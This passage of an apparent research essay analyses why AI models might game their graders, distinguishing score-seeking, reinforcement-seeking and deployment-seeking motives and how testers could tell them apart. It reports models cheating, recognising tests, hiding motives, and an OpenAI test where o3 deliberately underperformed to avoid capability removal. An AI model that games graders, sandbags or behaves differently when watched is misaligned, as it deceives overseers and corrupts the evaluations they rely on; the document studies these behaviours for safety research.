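Researchers face a similar uncertainty when safety training reduces cheating. Most of the improvement may come from the model learning not to cheat, and some from it learning to recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same run, in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders during training. A large drop in cheating on familiar tests therefore isn't enough to show that the model has stopped cheating altogether.

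### Wanting a score, an update or a future

Even if a model tries to please its grader, its goal may be something other than the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a range of possible motives. A classic reward-seeker aims for a high reward in the current episode. Another model might aim for training to reinforce each of its actions, and a third might aim to be deployed, whatever reward it gets. Redwood considers these other motives about as plausible as reward-seeking, because they are also simple goals that lead to success across many training tasks.

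The motives are hard to separate in normal training because a high score usually leads to reinforcement, and a model that scores well is also more likely to reach users. A large grader gap is therefore compatible with all of these motives. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave the motive open, since their definition covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to gain something else.

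Wanting a score and wanting reinforcement can come apart because many training methods subtract a baseline. Suppose a model can choose between two tasks. It expects to score 0.9 on the first, where the average score is 0.95, and 0.6 on the second, where the average is 0.2. The advantages are

0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05 and 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4

A model that seeks a high score should choose the first task, even though training would then make its actions slightly less likely. One that seeks reinforcement should choose the second.

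A tester could also offer a high score with a credible promise that no update will follow. This would attract a model that seeks the score, but not one that seeks reinforcement. A model that seeks deployment should accept a low score if it believes that doing so will get it deployed.

Redwood expects that an idealised reward-seeker would probably be noticeable at first, for instance through what it calls honest tests, in which a tester offers a high score for an unwanted action and actually gives that score. Such a model has little reason to hide its motive, because the action earns it the reward it seeks. A model that seeks deployment may behave better under the same offer, since revealing its motive could keep it from being deployed.

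The difference also affects what developers can do about an unwanted motive. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that a model that only wants a high score from a grader is easy to satisfy, because developers can supply the score without changing the version that people use. They could also satisfy a wish for reinforcement fairly easily by updating a separate copy, provided that the model doesn't care whether that copy does important work. Neither method can satisfy a model that wants influence over the deployed version. Redwood doesn't expect this approach to work indefinitely as models become more capable.

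One of OpenAI's tests hints that deployment can matter to a model. The model learns that if it scores high, developers will remove some of its abilities and not deploy it, and then it answers questions. Deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% of samples at the end of o3's capabilities training to 10.8% in the released model, while metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. OpenAI thinks the consequences for deployment or for the model's abilities were at least part of the motive.

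The model may instead have stayed below the threshold because it predicted that a hidden grader would reward this. A tester could separate these explanations by training copies of the model on documents that say graders always reward correct answers, then repeating the questions. The copies should stop underperforming if the model was seeking the grader's approval, and continue if it was trying to be deployed.
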